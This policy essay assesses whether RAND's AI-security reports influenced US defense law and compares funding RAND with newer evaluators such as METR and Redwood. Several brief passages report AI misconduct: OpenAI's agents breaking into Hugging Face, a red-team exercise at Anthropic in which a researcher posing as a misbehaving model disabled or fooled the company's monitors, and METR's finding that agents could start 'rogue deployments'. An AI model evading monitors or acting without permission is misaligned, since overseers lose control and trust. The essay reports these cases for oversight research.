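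In the United States, the outside organizations are much larger than the government's own AI safety body. RAND takes in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts AISI's budget at about $80 million, roughly eight times its counterpart's. The comparison with RAND is rough because most of RAND's revenue is unrelated to AI, but no British institute in this field appears close to rivaling AISI in testing models. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the Lords in June that AISI was among a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release.

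Safety philanthropy matters in Britain too, but mostly at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The FCDO paid for RAND Europe's study of attacks on military AI, and CETaS depends largely on public money. A British minister who wants advice on AI risk therefore needs donor-funded institutes less than a member of Congress does. But the donor-funded center was the one that publicly told the government it lacked emergency powers, and a department is less likely to commission a report that says this about itself.

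British institutes also work directly with AISI. RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, ran three crisis games for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, using RAND's "Day After" format. According to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), each game had 15 to 20 players and drew on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

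For the central warning about loss of control, though, Burnham relied on AISI's letter. He read its conclusion to the Liaison Committee and had AISI publish the letter so that members of Parliament could check what his advisers had told him. RAND's drafts for Biden's executive order were never read out or published in this way.

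## How can one tell whether a report changed policy?

When a research center gives advice in private, as RAND did with its drafts for Biden's White House, outsiders have to judge its influence from indirect evidence. RAND's security levels are a good test case because some of that evidence is public. Google DeepMind used them in its safety policy, the RAND report's lead author built a proposal for a national program around them, and in December 2025 Congress passed a law on protecting military AI that includes a clause headed "Security levels".

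RAND clearly changed the vocabulary of AI security and may have changed the law, but there is hardly any evidence yet that the law has changed how anyone protects a model.

### Why citations and similar wording prove little

Research centers like to count how often newspapers and officials cite them, because the numbers are easy to collect. In *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, the political scientist Donald Abelson made such counts for American and Canadian think tanks. He warned that the counts measure how visible a think tank is, not whether it changed a decision.

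Citations don't reliably show whether a report changed policy. A senator's staff may decide what they want and then look for a respectable report to cite in support. Carol Weiss, who studied how officials use social research, called this using research as political ammunition. She also found that officials absorb ideas over years from briefings, articles and colleagues, often without being able to name the study an idea came from, so a study can influence policy without being cited.

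Similar wording in a report and a law can also mislead. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reviewed the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defense policy, six days before it took effect. In *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), the company wrote that one section "closely reflects" its own policy work and that three others contain principles it recommends, including that people must be able to switch off a model that misbehaves.

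Apollo did not claim to have caused any of this, and it pointed out that the principles were central to earlier Pentagon policies. Congress and Apollo could both have taken them from those policies.

A match between a report and a policy is better evidence of influence when two people are unlikely to come up with the same detail independently. RAND's testimony and Biden's executive order shared such a detail, the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, but the match doesn't show who thought of it first. John Kingdon, who interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, concluded that one could trace an idea's origin back indefinitely, since everybody got it from somebody else. He thought it more useful to ask why an idea caught on when it did.

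### Process tracing

Process tracing is a method for testing a causal claim about a single case. A researcher lists the steps by which the cause would have produced the effect, then checks whether each step left the expected evidence. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera gave the two most useful tests their names in the 1990s.

A hoop test checks for something that must be there if the claim is true. For example, if RAND's report influenced a law, its drafters must have had access to the report, or to something based on it, before they finished. A claim that fails this test is almost certainly wrong, but passing shows only that the claim is possible, because many reports come out before any given law.

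A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain if the report had not changed policy, such as an email in which a committee staff member pastes RAND's definitions into a draft bill. Finding such an email would nearly settle the matter, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence against the claim, since most such emails never become public.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that RAND influenced a law.

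| | Hoop test | Smoking-gun test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of finding the evidence if RAND did influence the law | 95% | 20% |
| Chance of finding it if RAND did not | 60% | 1% |
| Reader's new estimate if the evidence turns up | 40% | 90% |
| Reader's new estimate if it does not | 5% | 26% |

The new estimates come from Bayes' rule. For the hoop test, RAND mattered and the evidence turns up in 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5 percent of all cases. The evidence also turns up in 0.70 × 0.60 = 42 percent of all cases without RAND having mattered. When the evidence turns up, the probability that RAND mattered is therefore 28.5 / (28.5 + 42), or about 40 percent.

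A researcher also has to look for rival causes and test them in the same way. This is difficult because the report may have contributed to a rival cause. If an advocacy group persuaded Congress to pass a law, RAND's influence seems smaller, unless the group got its proposal from RAND's report.

### From RAND's report to company policies

The clearest trace of a report's influence is at Google DeepMind. The company planned to apply SL2, the second of RAND's five security levels, to models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes the company's plans. Nevo, who wrote the essay, was also the lead author of RAND's report on model weights.

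This is clear evidence that the report changed the vocabulary of AI developers' policies. DeepMind took its numbered levels from RAND, and other developers' policies cited the report too. The borrowing is much weaker evidence of better security. Nevo brought it up as a complaint, since SL2 would not stop a crime syndicate or a disloyal employee. A company can adopt RAND's scale and then choose a low level on it, or use the scale to describe protections it already had. According to Nevo, OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

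It is harder to tell whether RAND influenced Anthropic. In September 2023, shortly before RAND's interim report came out, Anthropic published its own scale, the AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. So it did not need RAND for the idea of levels. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding its model weights. RAND had recommended such limits a year earlier, but other safety researchers had also been discussing them.

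RAND also interviewed senior staff at frontier AI companies, so some of its recommendations may describe what those companies were already planning. Companies also have a commercial reason to prevent theft, and would have spent more on security as their models became more valuable, with or without a report.

The claim that RAND changed what companies do passes the hoop test, because at least some of the companies' measures came after the report and resemble those it describes. A smoking gun would be a security manager's statement that the company added a protection, or added it sooner, because of RAND's benchmark.

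### Proposals for Washington

Nevo's essay also used the levels in a proposal for the federal government. The National Security Council and the White House science office would lead a two-to-three-year program to study whether the government could build a data center that meets "RAND Security Level 5", and then to build small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them. Every quarter, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would try to break into strategically important AI systems using the methods of a real foreign intelligence service.

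The essay shows that someone offered the levels to Washington. Because that person had helped to invent them, it doesn't show that anyone else in Washington had adopted them.

Friedman (2025) reported in *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement* that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a defense bill by July 14, 2025, that included a security framework for buying AI. Nevo's essay is undated, but it refers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name the government gave its AI testing body in June 2025. The essay therefore can't have appeared in its present form much more than a month before the committee acted. That is very late to have prompted the Senate provision, although the essay could have affected the negotiations over the final text that autumn.

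RAND's original report had been public since May 2024, and RAND has staff whose job is to brief Congress. The claim that the levels could have reached the drafters in time therefore easily passes its hoop test, even if the essay played no part.

Another organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for rules on AI, claims credit for the security provision. Its *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* says the group "directly advocated" for the provision and praises it for addressing model theft. Groups tend to be generous when describing their own successes to supporters, but this claim is more direct than anything that connects RAND to the text. The group doesn't mention RAND there, so it is unclear whether its advocacy was an alternative to RAND's influence or the way that influence reached Congress.

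### What Section 1513 requires

The provision became Section 1513 of the NDAA for fiscal 2026, which took effect on December 18, 2025. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of physical and computer security standards for the AI systems the Pentagon acquires. The Pentagon must then require its AI contractors to follow them.

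The clause headed "Security levels" requires the framework to protect the most capable AI systems against the attackers most interested in them, but it does not list any levels. The framework's strictest requirements must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", a term that covers the government's intelligence, weapons and classified systems.

| | RAND's 2024 report | Section 1513 |
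|---|---|---|
| Grades of protection | Five, each with its own benchmark | Not numbered; only the strictest is described |
| Attackers | Five classes, defined by people, time and money | Highly capable "cyber threat actors", with no definition |
| Whose systems | Any frontier developer's | Those the Pentagon acquires |
| What to protect | Model weights | Weights, source code, methods, training data and evaluation software |
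| How much protection a model needs | Left to the reader | In proportion to the harm if someone steals it or tampers with it |
| Existing standards to build on | RAND's own list of 38 kinds of attack | NIST's Special Publication 800 series and the Pentagon's contractor certification |

RAND and Congress both start by considering the attacker, name model weights as something to protect, and want the most dangerous models guarded about as well as government secrets. Congress also added a step that RAND had left out, requiring someone to judge how harmful a theft would be before deciding how much security to demand.

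But the Pentagon certification that Section 1513 refers to, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), already sorts defense contractors into three levels according to the information they handle. A drafter who had worked on CMMC could have written "Security levels" without knowing about RAND's. The rest of the clause fits this explanation well, since its requirements are meant to apply, as far as possible, to all the Pentagon's software.

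Section 1513 passes the hoop tests. It came after RAND's report, it covers weights, and it reserves the strictest protection for the likely targets of the most capable attackers. These three tests are not independent, because almost any 2025 law about the theft of advanced AI would have passed all of them. With the invented numbers above, an estimate nearer 40 percent would therefore be more sensible than the 63 percent a reader would reach by starting at 30 percent and treating the tests as independent.

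No conclusive evidence has turned up that RAND's report shaped the section. The section doesn't use the report's SL numbers, classify attackers by staff and budget, or mention RAND. The missing name is only weak evidence against influence, because Congress normally refers agencies to official standards and would probably have named NIST and CMMC even if a staff member had consulted the report while drafting. Settling the question would require someone to publish dated drafts or a committee staff member to explain where the clause came from.

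RAND may also have influenced another part of the same act. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). This is closer to RAND's original worry than purchasing rules are, but a concern about foreign spies is even less distinctive of RAND than the word "levels".

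### After the law passed

Congress gave the Pentagon no deadline for finishing the framework. The only date it set was for a progress update, due June 16, 2026, 180 days after the law took effect. In *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring warned contractors not to expect quick results, noting that CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act and was not finalized until autumn 2025.

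The Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets* noted over the summer that the June deadline had passed. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update or a draft of the framework, but the law requires only that the update go to the defense committees of Congress. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the work is late or just not public.

The framework is likely to be modest, because Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh better security against slowing AI down, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth favors speed. His AI strategy of January 2026 includes the phrase "speed wins" and accepts "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. Hegseth has also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to remove obstacles to the department's use of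 AI, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. But Kraus thinks cybersecurity is one area of AI safety where Congress and the Pentagon seem to agree, so security rules may fare better than rules about testing.

The framework could still provide better evidence about RAND's influence than the law did. The SL5 Task Force wrote its draft standard as an addition to one of the NIST publications that Section 1513 names, so Pentagon officials could easily borrow from it. If the framework contains the task force's "weight enclaves" or RAND's attacker classes, that would be the direct evidence of borrowing that the statute lacks.

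Congress has meanwhile moved from preventing thefts toward requiring companies to report them. On June 2, 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would require companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon to report a theft of model weights, or a model's attempt to copy out its own weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. Companies would have seven days to report deceptive behavior, evasion of safeguards or unauthorized autonomous action by a model.

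The bill came the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it comes closer than anything in Section 1513 to putting loss of control into federal law. But it sets no security levels, and it went to the Armed Services Committee, where many bills never advance.

The House version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA includes a reporting program for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for putting new AI models into use quickly. The claim that the reporting program came from Gillibrand's bill fails a hoop test, because the subcommittee text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* dates from May 21, twelve days before she introduced the bill. (Section 1513 of that text is about autonomous weapons and is unrelated to the earlier Section 1513.)

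The fiscal 2027 defense policy bill has moved slowly. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on July 14, and the House passed its version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff and Republican Senator Jim Banks offered an amendment on "adversarial threats and AI security risks". The Congressional Record lists it as lying on the table, meaning the Senate had not taken it up. In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain after Democratic victories in the midterms.

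### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 act also orders the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast how advanced AI might develop toward AGI, assess what adversaries are doing, and write a policy for adopting and controlling such systems. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

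RAND can plausibly claim some of the credit for Section 1535. In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre told a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI was worth planning for, and the Senate's defense bill that year contained a forerunner of the section. Both the timing and the audience support RAND's claim. Congress also asked for ways to keep people able to override AI, which is consistent with Mitre's warning about artificial entities with agency.

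The committee's tasks match the details of Mitre's RAND paper less well. None of the tasks that Basumallik and colleagues describe is about instability, the risk of war that was one of Mitre's five problems. Most concern how the Pentagon would use AGI and what adversaries might do with it, subjects that would occur to a defense official without RAND's help.

Here too, the rival cause is stronger. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped shape both the House and Senate versions, and it identifies the two provisions that Congress merged. Nobody checked this account, which makes the small mistake of naming the Secretary of Defense, rather than his deputy, as the committee's leader. RAND's testimony may have made the subject respectable while the lobbyists worked on the wording, in which case both could have been necessary.

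The committee has limited powers, and Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. It must meet at least once every three months, so Basumallik and colleagues estimate it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its senior members could easily leave the work to subordinates, who would write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the difficult disagreements.

The Pentagon had to establish the committee by April 1, 2026. In March, Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the plans within 60 days, which suggests at least one senator cared about the outcome. As of June 30, there was no public sign that the committee existed or had met, but the Pentagon didn't have to announce it.

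The term AGI now appears in American law. Kraus notes that an earlier version of the act defined it as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks", but the final version leaves it undefined. Other groups have also adopted the term. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of requests from an organization that supports veterans in Congress, asks for an assessment of China's progress toward AGI in the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. It also asks that the department's chief AI officer be responsible for threats from AGI.

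### A recommendation that went nowhere

Research centers seldom publish lists of their failures, which makes their successes hard to judge. If a center makes 50 recommendations a year and Congress would have done something similar to five of them anyway, the center can report five successes every year without having influenced anyone.

RAND's clearest failure on AI is Jeff Alstott's 2023 proposal to license advanced AI, and his advice that outsiders assess the most powerful models before release. Licensing got plenty of attention in Congress and the press, but Congress has not passed a law requiring licenses for frontier models or letting an outside assessor stop a release.

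This failure is informative because parts of Alstott's other advice closely resemble Biden's executive order, and he had the same employer, donors and contacts in both cases. None of these can explain why one idea advanced and the other did not.

A better explanation is that officials adopted the proposals they wanted and were able to carry out. Licensing needed a new law and had determined opponents, whereas Biden could require companies to report without a new law. Section 1513 fits this explanation because the Pentagon already set security rules for its contractors, and Congress only had to extend them to AI. If this is right, RAND's influence is greatest where an agency can adopt an idea by adding to something it already does.

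The licensing proposal may still have had some effect. Staff members who read it may have understood the technology better afterwards, and some may have become more willing to accept milder rules. Weiss's work gives good reason to expect such effects, but they are nearly impossible to trace, and a research center could claim them for any proposal that failed.

### Vocabulary, law, spending and practice

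People who argue about RAND's influence often mean different things by "influence". A new term can spread without any change in the law, and Congress can pass a law that an agency barely carries out. The three cases have reached very different stages.

| | RAND's security levels | AGI as a defense problem | Licensing and outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Several developers' policies cite RAND's report | The term AGI is in a federal statute | Widely debated in 2023 |
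| Law | Section 1513 is similar; RAND's part is unproven | Section 1535; RAND's part is plausible, but lobbyists have a more direct claim | No federal law |
| Spending | No dedicated money in Section 1513 | No staff or budget for the committee | None |
| Practice | Some company measures resemble RAND's; no public Pentagon framework | No public sign by June 30, 2026, that the committee had met | No federal licensing system |

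Spending is the weakest row, and probably the best guide to how much Congress cares. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon's plan to identify the resources it needs and how to fund them, but doesn't provide any. By contrast, the same act authorized $150 million a year for two years for a program that restricts American investment in sensitive technology in China and other countries. By Kraus's calculation, that was about nine times what the Treasury had asked for in early 2024.

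A change in practice would be easiest to show through contracts. Once the Pentagon amends its purchasing rules, an AI laboratory that wants its contracts will have to meet specific requirements by a specific date. An auditor could then compare the laboratory's protections before and after, and ask its security staff which changes they would have made anyway.

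## Should a safety funder back established centers or build new organizations?

A foundation worried about AI can fund an established center such as RAND or the creation of new groups that work only on AI. It can't easily choose by results, because little is known about how much RAND's reports changed policy. But it can compare what each organization has access to, how fast it works, and who could cut off its money.

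METR and Redwood Research are the obvious newer groups to compare with RAND. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started METR inside another nonprofit in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It became independent in December 2023. Redwood is a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. OpenAI brought in both groups as outside investigators of its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

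### Why the grant totals don't settle it

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, which runs on a $36 million grant. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

| Recipient | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---:|---|
| RAND | $32 million | Open Philanthropy's technology policy gifts, April 2023 to May 2025 |
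| Canary (RAND and METR) | About $38 million | Audacious Project donors, 2024 |
| METR | About $71 million | Commitments from all donors in six months of 2026 |
| Redwood | $36 million | One grant, reported in September 2026 |

These figures cover different periods. Protos doubled METR's six-month total of $71 million to get an "annualized" $142 million, but donors often promise several years of support at once. METR's revenue in 2024 was $13.6 million, according to GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*, a page based on tax filings. At that rate, $71 million is about five years of revenue.

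Redwood's earlier grants show the same problem. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.42 million when it was new, then $10.7 million for 18 months, and later $5.3 million. The 18-month grant comes to about $7 million a year. If Redwood still spent at that rate, $36 million would last five years, but if it has tripled its spending, the money will last only 20 months.

Even annual figures wouldn't measure value for money. RAND's gifts paid for research at an organization that other clients already supported, while Redwood's grants had to support the whole organization. AI companies also give METR free use of their models, which would otherwise be a significant expense. And nobody has a good way to compare the value of RAND's security levels with that of a METR report on a particular company.

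A funder would also need to know what would have happened without its money. If RAND would have spent $1 million of its reserves on a study anyway, a $2 million gift for that study buys only $1 million of extra work on the subject. A funder could also pay the entire cost of a new group and get nothing useful if the group fails.

### Government secrets and company secrets

RAND has a large advantage with classified material. An organization needs a facility clearance to hold it, and can get one only if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it for work that requires classified information. RAND has worked under such arrangements for decades.

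Funding a RAND project doesn't give the researchers access to classified information, because an agency still has to decide that the project needs it. RAND's security clearance is most useful if an official reads the donor-funded report and then asks RAND for a classified version.

METR has better access to the companies. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, along with nonpublic information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not yet have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

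One METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, playing the role of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. An analyst who only interviewed Anthropic's security staff might never have learned this. Six METR researchers have since received company laptops, office space and access close to an employee's, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

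Access to company secrets comes with restrictions too. Under this arrangement, Anthropic can't block METR's publications, but it can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit with a lower level of access, needs Anthropic's permission to publish at all.

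In November 2026 METR reported that AI was roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. Readers of METR's report therefore cannot see all the evidence behind those conclusions, much like someone without a clearance reading the public summary of a RAND study.

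Newer groups can also reach officials. On September 30, 2026, less than three years after METR became independent, its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face incident. METR also gives the European AI Office technical help and works with Britain's AISI. But RAND's analysts had been testifying about AI risk since 2023, before any such incident had made the subject urgent, and a young METR would probably have found that harder.

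Intermediaries have to protect the secrets they are given, and RAND has much more experience of this than METR, though the Pentagon Papers came from RAND's files. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

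### Reputation, hiring and speed

Officials in many agencies know RAND for its work on many subjects. METR's reputation depends much more on a few measurements, especially its chart of how long a task AI models can complete. That reputation was good enough for OpenAI to call METR in, but it is narrow. The full title of METR's latest evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If the chart stopped being informative, METR would have less other work to support its reputation than RAND has.

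Money hasn't solved METR's hiring problem. According to Business Standard, Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to find enough researchers. Still, it hired several people between March and June 2026, including some from leading doctoral programs and an experienced chief operating officer.

AI companies compete for the same people. Hashim notes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in economics, philosophy or political science. Joining a company also gives a researcher internal access to its models. RAND faces this competition too, but it can move its own economists and defense analysts onto an AI project. They would be useful for a crisis game but much less useful for testing whether a model can evade its monitors.

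Newer groups seem to publish faster, although the comparison is rough. METR reported in August 2026 on an attack from July. RAND held its expert workshop on algorithmic insights in May 2025 and published the report 14 months later. A catalogue of 44 kinds of attack needs more consultation than an account of one incident, so the type of work explains some of the difference. METR also takes longer on some work. It published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in late October and early November.

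### Overhead, and who sets the agenda

GiveRadar puts program spending at 84 percent of METR's total, which leaves 16 percent for administration and fundraising. RAND's tax filing covers the entire organization, so it doesn't give a comparable figure for the AI centers. Low overhead isn't always a good sign. METR spent more on security after its near misses, which made it a safer place to keep secrets, whether or not it raised overhead.

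Part of the overhead falls on the funder. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says this shortage could delay much of the new money by years. One large gift to RAND takes less of grantmakers' time than ten small grants to founders they have never met. But the $36 million grant to Redwood suggests that supporting a new group can be just as easy once it has proved itself.

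The shortage also limits how well anyone can vet new groups. Mowshowitz helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of METR's supporters. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), he writes that he could not seriously investigate all the promising applications and had to rely on rules of thumb. A funder in that position may reasonably prefer RAND, which at least has a long record to examine.

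A donor can usually predict what a specialized group will study better than what a broad research center will. METR exists to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, so even an unrestricted gift will probably fund work close to that. Open Philanthropy's discretionary gifts to RAND paid for work on AI, but also for the graduate school and a center on China. Directed gifts reduce this uncertainty but give the donor more influence.

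Starting a group gives a funder even more influence. Hazell describes how grantmakers recruit founders and suggest projects. A founder who depends on one grantmaker for next year's salaries has little reason to pick a subject that grantmaker dislikes. Coefficient Giving's new Project Tailwind offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. It includes a list of ideas Coefficient would like someone to pursue.

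### Neither choice avoids political attack

In September 2024, Senator Cruz accused RAND of carrying its donors' views into government. Two years later, Kevin Bass made a related accusation against METR in a post that was viewed nearly five million times. Neither organization lost its standing with the government. Security agencies remained RAND's main source of income, and METR testified to the Senate about two weeks after Bass's post.

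Critics with no interest in AI can attack an organization because of its donors. Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* attacks Coefficient Giving over old grants for criminal justice reform, which a spokesperson said had ended in 2021. RAND and Redwood have both taken money from Coefficient Giving, so a hostile member of Congress could use the article against either. RAND has more to lose because Congress votes on its clients' budgets, but it also has clients in many agencies who rely on its work.

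### Canary as a middle course

RAND and METR's joint program, Canary, develops tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models. The Audacious Project, which TED hosts, chose to fund it in 2024. METR said at the time that it would test whether models can act as autonomous agents, while RAND would concentrate on whether people could misuse them.

Canary seems to have helped METR a great deal. METR calls the Audacious money its "first institutional-scale funding". The Audacious donors include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, who are better known for supporting health and education than AI safety. RAND's reputation may have reassured them, though METR might have won them over without it. Either way, a funder can use a joint grant to support a young organization while an older one takes on part of the work.

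There is less evidence that RAND and METR have combined their strengths. RAND says that Canary includes biosecurity research. METR called RAND's evaluations "parallel" to its own, and its list of updates since 2024 includes a project with Redwood but none with RAND. They may cooperate privately, but from the public record, Canary looks more like two programs sharing a grant than a way for METR's findings to reach RAND's government clients.

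### When a government stops paying

In spring 2025, MITRE told the state of Virginia that it would lay off 442 people in McLean, after the Trump administration canceled more than $28 million of its contracts. That same month, its contract to run the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program came within a day of lapsing. The program gives each publicly known software flaw a standard number, so that different organizations can tell they are discussing the same one.

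On April 15, 2025, MITRE's Yosry Barsoum warned the board of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program that MITRE's contract to run it would expire the next day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which pays for the program, then extended the contract for 11 months. Some board members announced a foundation to make the program independent of a single government sponsor. Security teams worldwide used CVE's catalog of software flaws, and almost nobody thought the program should end, yet it nearly lost its funding. A study of loss of control over AI would have far fewer defenders if its funding were threatened.

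### When the donors own AI shares

Newer groups depend on a small number of donors, some of whom own shares in the companies they worry about. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80 percent of their value within two years. If a foundation held 40 percent of its assets in such companies (an invented figure), it would lose 32 percent of its total assets in that fall. The groups it supports would probably all be affected at the same time.

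Stan calls independent scrutiny of frontier AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Semafor in September 2026 that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since gone public.

One person Chen consulted suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI slowed down. That is a fair point if disappointing technology causes the crash, but it is much less reassuring if share prices fall after a serious accident, when evaluators would be needed most.

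The shares also create an awkward incentive, because an evaluation that persuaded a government to halt a model could reduce the wealth of the people who pay for evaluations. METR's findings about Anthropic's monitors don't suggest that METR has gone easy on the company. METR takes no money from AI companies and now refuses gifts from their employees, though Barnes once described it in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* as open to such gifts within limits.

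METR also gets its funding from a wide range of sources. It lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AISI among its supporters, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, depends more on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* records at least $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026.

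A long list of funders can overstate how many independent sources of money a group has. FAR.AI, another safety research group, secured over $30 million in 2025 from supporters that include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and Georgetown's CSET, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But CSET got nearly all its own money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, so some of CSET's support may have come indirectly from Coefficient Giving.

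RAND's AI centers rely on some of the same AI donors as new organizations do, and on RAND's other income, most of which comes from government. A funder who chooses RAND to avoid the risks of depending on AI wealth therefore still takes on some of them, along with the risks of depending on government money. RAND as a whole would easily survive losing its AI donors, but its AI centers might not.

### What funders and critics argue

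Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving, says it has a strong record of starting valuable organizations that would not otherwise have existed. Redwood is a good example. Open Philanthropy supported it when it was new, and five years later OpenAI asked it to help investigate one of the most serious AI incidents so far. To judge Coefficient Giving's overall record, a funder would also need to count the groups that closed or produced little, and ask whether Redwood's founders would have done similar work elsewhere.

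The best argument against starting more groups is the shortage of people. If only a few hundred researchers can evaluate a frontier model well (an illustrative guess), a new organization mostly hires them away from existing ones, and each group then needs its own managers and security. Favaloro, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, wrote some years ago that he and his colleagues had found surprisingly few excellent technical projects ready for funding, a shortage that more money alone would not have fixed.

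Supporters of new organizations can answer that founders attract people who would never have applied to RAND. The Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman is starting the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January. If they would otherwise have stayed in pure mathematics, the institute will have made the AI safety field larger. It doesn't yet have results showing that mathematicians new to the subject can contribute much.

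Critics of established centers worry more about independence. A center that earns half its income from security agencies may hesitate to say that one of those agencies is using AI recklessly. A group that relies on Anthropic for access may be just as reluctant to criticize Anthropic. A funder should therefore avoid giving a research question to an organization that depends on whoever is likely to dislike the answer.

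### Choosing for a particular project

RAND is the better choice when an agency has to act on the result and already buys research from RAND, or when the work needs classified information or several kinds of expertise. METR or Redwood is better for work that needs AI engineers inside a company, or that has to be published within weeks. Starting a new group makes sense only if none of these organizations would take the subject seriously and the funder has found people who aren't already doing similar work.

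Suppose a foundation has $10 million and wants two studies. One is a classified assessment of whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a leading laboratory's model within two years. The other is a public evaluation of how much AI research the latest models can do without help.

The evaluation is easier to fund. METR says it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company, so the foundation should support METR's program in general rather than commission an assessment of a particular model. Kinniment and colleagues' update covers models that are already public, so no company could withhold access.

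The update also included work that is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. If the foundation cares about unreleased models, METR will need a company's cooperation, and the foundation should expect redactions.

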